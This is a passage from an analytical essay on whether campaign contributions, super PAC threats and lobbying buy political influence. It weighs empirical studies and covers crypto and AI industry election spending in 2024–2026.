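The best evidence on access comes from a randomised experiment. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group, was seeking support for a bill to ban a chemical. It asked the offices of 191 House members for a meeting with about a dozen of its local supporters, all of whom had given money to political campaigns. The members all belonged to one party, and none had yet co-sponsored the bill. Kalla and Broockman sorted the offices into sets of three similar ones and randomly chose one in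 each set to receive an email that described the supporters as "local campaign donors". The others received the same email with the words "local constituents" instead. Neither version suggested that the supporters had given to the member concerned.

When the email mentioned donors, the member of Congress or the chief of staff agreed to take part in the meeting in 8 of 64 cases (12.5 percent), compared with 3 of 127 (2.4 percent) when it mentioned constituents. With so few cases, the true ratio could be much smaller or larger than five to one, but chance alone would produce such a gap less than one time in a hundred. Donors were more likely to meet someone senior, but no more likely to get a meeting of some kind. About 52 percent of offices agreed to see donors, compared with 57 percent for constituents.

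The experiment can't show whether the meetings changed anything, because only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, too few to reveal an effect in either direction. The share was the same in both groups. The reason donors did better is unclear. Kalla and Broockman suggest in *How Campaign Money Facilitates Access to Policymakers* that offices may have hoped for contributions, assumed that donors knew more about policy, or taken the word "donors" as an implicit threat. The result also comes from only one organisation lobbying one party on one bill.

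In a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network, Kalla and Broockman argue that if ordinary donors get this treatment, big donors must get far more. Big donors probably do have more access, but their contributions may not add more access than ordinary donors' contributions do. Someone who runs a company with 10,000 employees in a state can usually see the state's senators without giving them anything, so a $3,500 cheque may matter less for that person than for a dozen unknown activists.

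An experiment with local governments found no evidence that officials treated political donors better than engaged citizens. For *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez (2020) sent public records requests to municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania. Making the request formally under freedom of information law did raise the response rate and shorten the wait. These findings are compatible with the result from Congress, because staff who handle records requests have a legal duty to answer and usually no campaign to fund, while members of Congress can choose whom they meet.

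### What investors think a friend in office is worth

If contributions buy something valuable, a company's shares should rise when a candidate it funded unexpectedly wins. Two studies of close elections tested this and got very different results.

Akey studied 13 special elections to Congress between 1998 and 2010, each decided by five percentage points or less, and 97 companies that had contributed to the candidates. In the days around each election, companies that had backed only the winner did better than companies that had backed only the loser. The gap was between 1.7 and 6.8 percent of the company's value, depending on the statistical model, with a median estimate of about 3 percent. There was no gap in special elections that weren't close, where investors could predict the result.

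Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch ran a similar but much larger comparison, which they summarise in a brief for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. It covered nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 companies. According to Kellogg Insight's *When Corporations Donate to Candidates, Are They Buying Influence?* (2017), a company's shares gained an average of 0.05 percent from its candidate's win, which could easily be chance. The researchers could rule out an average gain above 0.3 percent, a tenth of Akey's median. They also found no effect when they looked only at Senate races, only at races for governor, or only at larger or smaller companies. Powerful incumbents rarely face close races, so the researchers also followed betting odds in 119 Senate contests, and found that companies' shares didn't move with their candidates' chances.

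Both studies measure the same outcome, so the disagreement must come mostly from their samples and statistical power. Akey had a good reason to use special elections, because on a normal election day hundreds of seats are decided at once and it is hard to tell which result moved a share price. But 13 elections is a very small sample. Companies that back the same candidate are often in the same line of business, so one week's news about banks or farming could open a gap between the two groups. Dropping the most extreme elections one at a time didn't change Akey's result, which is somewhat reassuring. Even so, small studies tend to exaggerate the effects they find, because only a large estimate stands out from the noise.

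The size of Akey's estimate is also hard to believe. Twelve of the 13 races were for the House. For a company worth $10 billion, 3 percent is $300 million, a large gain from a connection to one new member out of 435. Akey accepts that a gift of at most $10,000 can't plausibly be worth so much, and treats the gift as a sign of a wider relationship. Companies in the study spent about $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to an incumbent. Akey also found smaller gains in regular elections, which are harder to dismiss as chance because they don't depend on the same 13 races. On balance, though, the larger study deserves more weight.

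Despite the study's result, contributions might still be an excellent investment, because companies give so little. The median company in the data was worth about $1 billion and gave $3,750 in an election cycle. A 0.05 percent gain in that company's value would be $500,000. The 0.3 percent gain that the study couldn't rule out would be $3 million, or 800 times what the company gave.

A test of corporate giving as a whole has the same limitation. In *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment from Campaign Contributions*, Ansolabehere, Snyder and Ueda (2004) checked whether donors' share prices moved when Congress, regulators and courts changed what companies could give, first in the 1970s and again in 2002 and 2003. The changes had no apparent effect. But they calculate that if a company with $5 billion in profit doubled its money on $1 million of contributions, its profit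 would rise by only 0.02 percent. A good return could therefore be too small to show up in share prices, although the test does rule out enormous returns for donors in general.

### Decisions about one firm

A permit, a public contract or an exemption is much more like a rule on one person or firm than a vote in Congress is. There is less evidence on these decisions, but a larger share of it suggests that contributions affect them.

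Two studies of the insurance industry seem to disagree about what contributions buy. One, *Do campaign contributions buy favorable policies?* (Fouirnaies and Fowler, 2021), used changes in state law that restricted what companies could give. It found little evidence, across a range of measures, that the industry did better where it could contribute, though states that elect their insurance commissioners may be an exception.

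Wen, in *Political Donations and Rent-Seeking*, followed individual health insurers from 2002 to 2022 and found large effects. In states with a record of corruption, insurers that gave more received more premium income from Medicaid and Medicare, the public programmes for people on low incomes and for older people, and regulators were less likely to send them corrective guidance after a financial examination. After the Supreme Court made corruption harder to prosecute in *McDonnell v. United States* (2016), insurers' income from the two programmes rose by about $15 million in high-corruption states relative to low-corruption ones.

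Both studies could be right. Contributions could help one insurer win a Medicaid contract over another without making the industry any richer, so an industry-wide study would find no effect. But other changes in those states after 2016 could have produced the pattern Wen found. Gifts to candidates for federal office also had stronger effects than gifts to state candidates, which is odd because state officials award the Medicaid contracts. Wen's explanation is that state politicians running for federal office care less about what voters at home think.

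Mayors often have considerable influence over individual building projects. *Returns to Political Contribution in Housing Markets* (Yu, 2020) examines more than 800,000 contributions from 1,022 municipal elections. Builders contributed around $1,000, and those who had backed the narrow winner of a mayoral race went on to sell 5 to 12 percent more new homes than those who had backed the runner-up.

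Yu's draft is preliminary, and it measures home sales, so it doesn't directly show that mayors approved more of their donors' projects. Builders of apartment blocks may also support the candidate who wants more apartment blocks, which could explain part of the result. Yu's price of $67,567 for a building permit is extrapolated from a model in which $1,000 buys about 0.015 of a permit, and no builder in the study paid that price.

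The study that comes closest to isolating one decision about one firm concerns tariffs. In 2018 the Trump administration began to tax imports from China and let companies apply for exemptions for particular products. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2024) examined about 7,000 applications, of which the administration approved 14.6 percent. It measured each company's contributions in the 2016 election cycle relative to the company's size. An increase of one standard deviation, a typical step up, in contributions to Republicans raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points. The same step up in contributions to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. An approval added about $51 million to the value of the median company.

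The companies made these gifts about two years before the tariffs, so they weren't trying to buy exemptions. Location and industry don't seem to explain the pattern. It also held when Fotak and colleagues looked only at products for which several companies had applied and received different answers. Whatever one thinks of the tariffs, it's hard to see how the public is served by giving one importer relief and denying it to a competitor for the same product.

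Fotak and colleagues interpret this as exchange. If contributions merely helped companies explain their case, giving to Democrats shouldn't have hurt them. But officials may have treated contributions as a record of loyalty, rewarding friends and punishing opponents without any bargain, which is closer to what Milyo calls cronyism. Either way, the punishments suggest another answer to Tullock's puzzle, since a company that gives to the losing side may be worse off than one that gives nothing.

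Applications that met the official criteria also did better, so politics didn't decide everything. Contributions made no difference in a parallel programme for steel and aluminium, which the Commerce Department ran with oversight from an inspector general. The China exemptions had no comparable oversight. This is at best suggestive evidence that oversight made the difference, because the two programmes differed in other ways too. In a brief for the Cato Institute, the researchers stress that their findings concern a single administration.

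Congress also grants tariff relief one company at a time. Ludema, Mayda and Mishra (2013), in *Protection for Free?*, studied more than 1,400 bills from 1999 to 2006, each written at the request of one importer to suspend the tariff on one product. Political spending, most of it on lobbying, shifted the odds in the spender's favour. Objections from domestic producers shifted them more, even when those producers spent nothing. About two-thirds of the contested bills faced opponents who spent nothing. Producers of similar goods had a reason to object and the government asked for their views, but neither is usually true of households that share the cost of a favour.

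### Small gifts and one large stake

An average over thousands of companies is a poor guide to the few that depend heavily on one official. Suppose that one political connection in a hundred is worth 5 percent of a company's value and the other 99 are worth nothing. The average would be 0.05 percent, the figure that Fowler, Garro and Spenkuch estimated. Their data can't show whether a few connections are worth a lot or none is worth much. To find the valuable ones, a researcher has to know in advance which companies need something and who will decide whether they get it, as Fotak and colleagues did.

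On this evidence, premise 2 is weak for small gifts and prominent votes in Congress. It is stronger where an official has discretion over individual firms and few people are watching, which is where Engstrom suspected capture would be. But that judgment relies on fewer and weaker studies. None was randomised, and the two that found the largest effects, on home sales and health insurance, are working papers.

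The caps on contributions also weaken the connection between premise 1 and premise 2. A company with $20 billion at stake can give a federal candidate no more through its PAC than one with $200,000 at stake. It can support more candidates, and its executives can give in their own names, but it soon runs out of legal ways to contribute more. Outside spending is not capped, and the prospect of it may affect legislators who never receive a contribution. Kalla and Broockman compare researchers who study only the money donors spend to police who judge the role of guns in robbery by counting the shots fired.

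## The threat of election spending: crypto and AI super PACs

A super PAC can change a legislator's vote without spending any money if she fears it will spend $10 million to unseat her. Campaign finance records would not show that influence. Crypto companies built a very large super PAC for the 2024 elections, and AI companies, executives and investors copied the idea for 2026.

### How a threat works when nobody carries it out

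Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003), in *Capture by Threat*, model politicians who face groups able to harass them. Without such groups, politicians who want to be re-elected would choose good policies in all circumstances, but under threat they do so only in some. Even an honest and able leader may adopt a bad policy to avoid the harassment that refusing would bring, so voters can't prevent this kind of capture just by electing honest people. They conclude that the public will want to make harassment more expensive, and add that voters may be right to ignore bad press about a politician's private life.

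The harassment they had in mind ranged from rumours to lawsuits and violence. Election spending is lawful and much milder, but it threatens politicians' chances of winning, which most of them care about a great deal. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) models how such a threat would work. In the model, an interest group wants one policy that voters dislike, and doesn't care which of two candidates wins as long as the winner supports it. The candidates care only about winning. Supporting the policy loses a candidate some votes, and campaign money wins some back. The group tells both candidates in advance how much it will give each, depending on what each promises.

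Only the gap between the two candidates' funds matters, so a dollar for her opponent hurts a candidate as much as a dollar of her own helps. Let a candidate's support for the policy, s, be the amount of campaign money that would make up for the votes it loses her. The group can give either candidate at most M, and actually gives them g₁ and g₂. If candidate 1 agrees to the group's terms, she loses s₁ worth of votes and has a funding advantage of g₁ − g₂. If she refuses, she keeps those votes, but gets nothing from the group while her opponent gets M. She will agree as long as s₁ is no more than M + g₁ − g₂. The same reasoning applies to her opponent, so the most the group can get is

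s₁ = M + g₁ − g₂ and s₂ = M + g₂ − g₁

In Chamon and Kaplan's example, a group pays the stronger candidate $2,000 and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she refuses. The stronger candidate supports the policy as much as she would for a $12,000 gift, and the weaker one as much as he would for $8,000. The public record shows only the $2,000. Even if the group gave nothing, the threat of giving to the other side would still get it $10,000 worth of support from each candidate.

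The same formulas predict where the visible money will go. An extra dollar for candidate 1 buys the group a dollar more support from her but loses it a dollar of support from her opponent. In a close race, these effects roughly cancel out, so the group does better to keep its money and rely on threats. When candidate 1 is almost certain to win, her opponent's support is worth very little, so it makes sense to pay her. Such a group should therefore give mainly to safe winners, and never to both sides of a race.

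Chamon and Kaplan checked these predictions against PAC contributions in House elections from 1984 to 1990. PACs that divided their money between the parties together gave an average of about $182,000, in 2010 dollars, to each candidate who won by a wide margin and about $133,000 to each candidate in a closer race. They rarely gave to both candidates in the same race. Even where the winner got 51 percent or less, gifts that cancelled each other out made up only 7.4 percent of their money. But a PAC that only wanted access would also favour safe winners, and would avoid funding their opponents so as not to annoy them. The data fit the model but don't show that any threat worked. They also leave out independent expenditures, which are what super PACs make.

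A group spends nothing on a threat that works, so it can use the same money to threaten many people. In the 1998 election cycle, 17 sugar industry PACs held $800,000 in reserve. If they could credibly have threatened to spend all of it in each of the 435 House races, their threats would have added up to $348 million. Contribution caps reduced the total to about $48 million, but that was still 40 times what the PACs gave to House candidates. This offers another answer to Tullock's puzzle of why there is so little money in politics. Chamon and Kaplan expected that the end of limits on independent spending in 2010 would give groups with large reserves more influence, and might lead them to spend less.

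The group still has to make people believe it will carry out its threats, because punishing a legislator after a vote costs money and doesn't change the vote. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005), in *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, show why a group might do it anyway. In their model, the group deals with a series of officials who can each see how it treated the others, so punishing one can make later officials believe its threats. An official grants a favour if the payment is at least his loss from granting it minus the punishment he expects for refusing. In one numerical example, the favour would leave the official 3 units worse off and the punishment would leave him 1.3 units worse off, so if he is sure he would be punished for refusing, he will accept a payment of 1.7.

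A group that lets a refusal go unpunished shows that it is weak, and later officials will then demand the full 3. The group therefore has the most reason to punish early, when it still has many officials to deal with, and should want everyone to know about the punishment. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) finds in a related model that such punishments also discourage able people from going into politics, a cost to the public that would not show up in a study of votes.

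Under these models, it is hard to judge a group's influence from how much it spends. Heavy spending could mean that the group is building its reputation, while light spending could mean either that everyone already fears the group or that no one does.

### Fairshake's record

Fairshake is a super PAC funded largely by the crypto companies Coinbase and Ripple and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), it builds up a huge reserve, uses it to punish candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and gives money to allies and potential allies in both parties. The LPE Project, a network of legal scholars, says Fairshake spent close to $200 million in the 2024 cycle.

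About $40 million of that went towards defeating Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat who chaired the Senate Banking Committee and was sceptical of crypto. Brown lost, and White (2026) recalls in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake announced almost at once that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate". He might well have lost without Fairshake, since Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 percentage points that day and Brown lost by less than four.

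The industry got a law in July 2025, when the GENIUS Act set federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. It passed the Senate by 68 votes to 30 and the House by 308 to 122, with 18 Democratic senators and 102 House Democrats in favour. If Fairshake's threats worked, we would expect to see their effect in votes like these.

There are other good explanations, though. The 2024 election produced a president and majorities in both chambers who favoured crypto. In May 2024, six months before Brown's defeat, 71 House Democrats had already voted for a broader crypto bill. But that vote doesn't show how Democrats would have voted without Fairshake's spending, because Fairshake had by then spent about $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate primary. In May 2025 Senate Democrats, including some who backed the stablecoin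 bill, blocked it until they got changes. One of them was Ruben Gallego of Arizona, whom Fairshake had supported with about $10 million and who later voted for the revised bill. That looks more like bargaining than fear, although people who are afraid of a group can still bargain with it.

A Fairshake spokesman told an industry newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in the 2026 elections, or about 92 percent. White's count differs slightly and shows where the successes came from.

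| Type of race | Fairshake's side won | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was a clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
| Total | 84 of 92 | 91% |

A super PAC can raise its success rate by making small payments in races its candidates are going to win anyway. White describes this as a deliberate strategy that also rewards politicians for their loyalty. The 56 percent figure is more informative, but it doesn't measure the effect of the money either. To measure that effect, we'd have to know how many of the 18 races would have gone the same way without the money.

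Fairshake's record looks much worse when measured in dollars rather than races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went towards candidates who lost. The largest defeat was in Ohio, where the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop Brown from returning to the Senate in a special election, and he won. The industry had also spent tens of millions of dollars against him in 2024, when he lost, but less than it spent in the special election. The comparison is rough because his opponents were different, but it suggests that the national mood mattered more than the money, and it makes Fairshake's claim to have beaten him in 2024 harder to believe.

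Fairshake lost three of its four competitive general election races. It won only in Nebraska, where it spent almost $13.5 million against Dan Osborn, an independent. Crypto super PACs did better in competitive primaries and run-offs, where $30.8 million of the $48.5 million they spent supported winners. Primary voters can't use party labels to choose between candidates, so advertising may influence them more. But $10.3 million in spending did not stop Juliana Stratton from winning her primary in Illinois, and she went on to win a Senate seat.

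The Ohio campaign fits the reputation model better than the iceberg model, under which a group that cares about only one policy should save its money in a close race and rely on threats. Brown was a well-known target, and if Fairshake had ignored his return, other legislators might have concluded that they could survive its opposition. The donors may also simply have wanted a Republican senator. Whatever the motive, the result may have weakened future threats. White argues that much of the industry's leverage in Congress comes from legislators' fear of its dominance, and that this dominance is now much reduced.

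### Who pays for the AI super PACs

Leading the Future, the largest AI super PAC network, began in August 2025 with about $100 million. One of its leaders, Josh Vlasto, had worked for Fairshake. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the network wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, July 2026) describes a further aim of punishing lawmakers who push for state AI rules.

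*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced $125 million of the network's funding to five sources: Andreessen Horowitz, its founders Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna Brockman. The two founders gave $25 million each. With so few donors, the network hardly has a free-rider problem. It works through two other super PACs, Think Big for Democratic voters and American Mission for Republican ones, and had given each about $20 million by early November 2026.

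Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, started a few months later to oppose it. Its central body, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) group, so it doesn't have to name its donors. Anthropic has announced gifts to it totalling $40 million, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the network's election effort. Koltai found that Public First Action had passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, a super PAC that supports Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, a super PAC that supports Republicans, and $1 million to a bipartisan committee.

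Sledge reports that Anthropic barred Public First Action from spending Anthropic's donation on elections. If that condition covers the full $40 million, other donors must have supplied the $24.3 million that went to the three super PACs, and the public can't find out who most of those donors are. The condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for an organisation's other work frees up money from other donors for elections.

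Meta set up its own committees, including the American Technology Excellence Project and Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, which support state candidates who favour light regulation of AI. By early 2026 it had set aside about $65 million for these committees. National totals tend to leave this money out, but it could matter as much as the larger sums in federal races because states have passed most of the American laws on AI.

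Those totals vary a lot. *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), by Campaign Legal Center, an advocacy group that wants stricter limits on political money, adds up what AI companies and their leaders gave. Other counts cover what the super PACs spent. Rogelberg's *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (June 2026) used figures from the publication Transformer. Sledge worked from federal records, and Stan took a final figure from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker that White runs.

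| Count | Date (2026) | What it covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, in Rogelberg | 26 June | AI super PAC spending so far | over $50m |
| Campaign Legal Center | 29 September | Money given to super PACs and non-profits | over $180m |
| Sledge | 29 October | The two main networks' spending in primaries | $50.7m |
| Tech Influence Watch, in Stan | 5 November | AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats | $79m |

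Part of the gap between the amount given and the amount spent is money held in reserve, which makes the threat of further spending credible. But the gap also includes payments for things other than elections, so we can't count all of it as reserves. By Transformer's figures, groups that favour stronger safety rules had at that point spent almost $28 million and groups that favour lighter ones $22 million, although the first side had declared less money.

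### Payments through Delaware companies

Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as their donors. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center complained to the Federal Election Commission that Leading the Future's two partisan super PACs, American Mission and Think Big, had evaded the rule on reporting payments. The center's *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026) explains that each reported paying almost all its money to a single company for a wide range of goods and services. The companies had formed shortly after the super PACs did.

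According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026), the FEC complaint covers more than $10 million, over 90 percent of what the two committees had spent that year. Both companies registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October, more than $30 million had passed through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis.

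The Campaign Legal Center alleges in *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* that the companies must be passing the work on to established contractors, and argues that federal law requires a committee to name those contractors. Leading the Future did not respond to Sledge's request for comment.

The arrangement hides who made the advertisements and what each service cost, but not the main donors, who are already well known. This makes it harder to check whether a super PAC shares contractors with a candidate it supports, which is one way to look for illegal coordination. Hiding these details doesn't help a group threaten legislators, because the group needs them to know what it spent and why.

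### The race over Alex Bores

Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, co-wrote the RAISE Act, which makes large AI developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In 2026 he ran for Congress in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary. Estimates of the spending to support him vary. Stan reports about $15 million from Public First, while Rogelberg reports $19 million, which includes spending by other groups that favour AI safety rules. Sledge puts the two networks' combined spending for and against him at $21.3 million.

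Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 percent of the vote. Leading the Future probably did not cause this, as Lasher was already the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. The result also did not make the seat friendlier to the industry, because Lasher too had campaigned on AI safety and promised to pursue much the same regulation as Bores. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

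The spending makes more sense if it was aimed at other legislators. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who founded the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". As he sees it, Leading the Future wanted politicians to know that it would target anyone who pushed for AI regulation without the industry's input, and Public First wanted them to know that they could count on its support. In the reputation model, punishing the first well-known opponent is worth a lot of money even if the person who replaces him is no better.

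Chamon and Kaplan model only one interest group, but in their formulas a candidate cares only about the difference between her funds and her opponent's, so the threat would disappear if a second group reliably matched every dollar the first spent against her. In New York, Public First more than matched the industry's spending against Bores, and he still lost. Other legislators could conclude that the industry's opposition is dangerous, that Public First's help isn't worth much, or that neither made any difference because Lasher was going to win.

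The fight also drew attention to AI. Bores told Sledge that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found that the industry's money had made AI more visible to voters. If Culpepper is right that business does best on issues the public ignores, this attention hurt Leading the Future. The harm may have been modest in June, since a Blue Rose Research survey that Rogelberg cites ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance, though AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue.

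### The November results

After New York, the networks became more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and reported $34 million in cash. It eventually spent about $10 million, mostly in safe seats, and had just over $20 million left at the end.

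Some of the campaign finance experts Sledge interviewed think the networks had realised how unpopular AI was. But giving money to safe winners and holding a large reserve is also what Chamon and Kaplan predict for a group that relies on threats, and what a super PAC would do if it wanted a good success rate. According to White's *Election results*, which combines crypto and AI money, the super PACs achieved their aim in the primaries for 80 of 88 seats (91 percent), but only 72 percent of their primary money was on the winning side.

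The AI industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was in South Carolina, where two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate. She lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Stan also cites Fortune's tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either AI network lost.

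Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". That is generous to Public First, which spent the most on Bores and whose Republican candidates also did badly. In October, before election day, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Altman had good reason to distance OpenAI from an unpopular campaign that its president was helping to fund, but the remark is still notable from someone on that side of the dispute.

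None of this shows that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress, and in such a year almost any group that supported Republicans in close races would have lost most of them. Chow thinks anger over data centres helped the Democrats, and voters rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure about them that day. To separate the effect of AI money from the effect of a good year for Democrats, a researcher could compare Republicans who had AI money with Republicans in similar seats who didn't. If both groups did equally badly, neither the money nor any backlash against it made a noticeable difference.

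The advertisements make the results even harder to interpret. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that the ads often didn't mention AI. Leading the Future paid for ads in which Think Big praised Ben McAdams, a Democrat in Utah, for having "fought back against MAGA" and American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Public First's committees likewise supported a Republican and a Democrat in different Texas races with opposite messages about Trump.

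Anyone who won with the help of such advertisements can't claim that voters endorsed the sponsors' views on AI. This matters for premise 3, that money moves policy away from what the public would otherwise have chosen. Voters learn nothing about AI from an advertisement about Trump, but it may help elect someone whose votes on AI they would dislike.

### Whether legislators have changed position out of fear

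None of the reporting on the 2026 elections identifies a legislator who changed position on AI because of a super PAC, and Lasher didn't. Kovacevich suggested in June that AI companies might have little influence on the legislation itself, and Axios didn't expect Bores's defeat to scare other candidates away from AI safety. The argument that fear matters rests largely on the judgement of close observers such as White and on experienced donors' continued willingness to pay for threats, though Altman's remark suggests that donors can be wrong.

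It would be a mistake to conclude that nobody was afraid. A legislator who drops a bill to avoid a fight has every reason to give another explanation, and one who never drafts it doesn't have to explain anything. Several kinds of evidence could help:

- Some legislators have little to fear from a super PAC because they are retiring, or because they are senators who won't face voters for years. If threats work, these legislators should be less friendly to the industry than colleagues with similar views who face an election soon. It would be better still to compare how the same person votes before and after deciding to retire.
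- Legislators' positions should move soon after a super PAC announces a large reserve or attacks someone like them, even if it gives them nothing.
- Emails, drafts and interviews with former staff might show that an office weakened or abandoned a bill because of expected spending. This would be the most direct evidence, but it usually emerges only through lawsuits, investigations or leaks.

The 2026 election results make it possible to test White's claim that fear of Fairshake kept some legislators voting with the crypto industry. If White is right, some who supported the industry reluctantly should now become less supportive, even though its arguments haven't changed. The test should follow individual legislators, because the new Congress has different members and Democrats will control which bills come to a vote. Until someone runs a test like this, premise 2 is plausible for threats but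 unproven.

Some legislators are also much easier to threaten than others. With $20 million left, Leading the Future could afford to repeat its campaign against Bores about twice. If 40 members of Congress voted for a bill it opposes and it chose two of them at random to target, each would have a one in 20 chance of facing such a campaign. A member who acted alone could face the whole $20 million. A super PAC's reserve is therefore a much greater threat to the first person to sponsor a bill, or to the committee chair who decides whether it gets a hearing, than to members of a party that votes together. Decisions about sponsoring bills and holding hearings leave few traces in voting records.

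## Lobbying: information, help and connections

Congressional offices are short of staff, so lobbyists do much of the work of drafting bills, finding sponsors and counting votes. Researchers have three main accounts of why lobbyists' services are valuable. On the information account, lobbyists tell legislators things they don't know, such as how a bill would affect a factory in their district, and some legislators change position as a result. On the subsidy account, lobbyists give free labour to legislators who already agree with them. On the connections account, clients pay for a lobbyist's personal relationships with people in office. Accurate information can improve a rule, but free labour and personal access mostly help whoever can afford them.

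### Free labour for allies

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) reviews research showing that lobbyists spend most of their time with allied legislators, seldom approach undecided ones and avoid opponents. If they mainly tried to change minds, they would concentrate on the undecided. They also favour their strongest allies, which conflicts with one version of the information account. In that version, lobbyists visit allies to counter the other side's arguments, so they should visit wavering allies most. Vote-buying doesn't explain the pattern either, because legislators readily meet public interest groups that have no campaign money to offer, and often ask them to testify.

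Hall and Deardorff's explanation is that legislators care about many issues and have too little time for most of them. Suppose a senator's staff work 100 hours a week and spend 20 of them on a bill that a company wants. If a lobbyist takes over 10 of those 20 hours, the senator will probably spread the saved time across all her priorities, and if she keeps the same proportions, the bill gets only two extra hours. But if the lobbyist offers an hour of drafting or vote-counting for every hour her staff put in, the same 20 staff hours produce 40 hours of work on the bill. She may even move staff off other issues to take advantage of the offer. Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying resembles this second arrangement, which they compare to a matching grant.

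The theory predicts that lobbyists will give the most help to their strongest allies and to legislators who can do the most with it, such as committee chairs. It also predicts that lobbying will change how hard legislators work rather than how they vote. For example, a lobbyist's research and draft amendments could give a senator who already opposes a wealth tax the time to block it in committee. A study of recorded votes would therefore miss most of lobbying's effect.

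Hall and Deardorff built their theory partly to explain why lobbyists favour friendly legislators, a pattern scholars had known about since the 1960s. The pattern therefore supports the theory less than a successful new prediction would. Still, there are clear examples of lobbyists doing legislators' work. *Is It Whom You Know or What You Know* (Bertrand, Bombardini and Trebbi, 2014) cites a press report that lobbyists for the biotechnology company Genentech wrote all or part of the statements that more than a dozen House members made in the debate on health reform.

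### Whom lobbyists know

Many lobbyists used to work for a member of Congress. When that member leaves office, the lobbyist loses a contact but still knows as much about tax law or parliamentary procedure. If clients pay only for expertise, the lobbyist's income should stay the same.

Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen (2012), in *Revolving door lobbyists*, found that lobbyists who had worked for a senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when the senator left office. The fall was immediate and lasting, and it was larger for more senior senators. According to the working paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Value of Political Connections* (2010), revenue had not been falling beforehand, and it also dropped in a small group of cases where the senator left unexpectedly. This is evidence against the possibility that whatever ended the senator's career, such as a bad year for the party,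 also hurt the lobbyist's business. The lobbyists kept about three-quarters of their revenue, which could reflect their expertise and other contacts.

Bertrand and colleagues studied about 37,000 federal lobbyists between 1999 and 2008. They treated a lobbyist's personal campaign contributions, typically about $500, as a sign of an existing relationship with a politician. This measure is rough, since only 39 percent of the 127 lobbyists with relatives in Congress had given to the relative's campaign. Still, when a legislator moves from a committee that handles health care to one that handles defence, lobbyists with ties to that legislator become more likely to work on defence. This suggests that they are selling more than their knowledge of health care.

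Expertise matters too. Lobbyists who specialise in one subject are more likely than generalists to have ties to politicians of the opposite party, as we'd expect if those politicians wanted information and not just contact with allies. Lobbyists with expertise or connections tend to earn more, but the link is more consistent for connections. Lobbyists associated with a party earn more when it takes power, but specialists don't earn more when Congress becomes busy with their subject, because generalists start lobbying on it.

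These results rule out a pure information account, but they don't show that politicians do favours for old friends. John Boehner, then a leading House Republican, wrote in 2006 that members could not tell honest lobbyists from dishonest ones without long-standing personal relationships. If he was right, clients may be paying for a lobbyist the legislator will believe. The subsidy account could also explain the fall in revenue. A lobbyist who has spent years learning how one office works can no longer help that office once it closes, and the loss would be greatest when the senator was senior enough to get things done.

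Which explanation is correct may not matter much to a company facing a rule aimed at it alone. A company without connections in Congress can hire someone who has them. The people who would benefit from the rule could in principle do the same, but they would first have to solve Olson's problem of getting everyone to contribute.

### How a small change in the odds can pay

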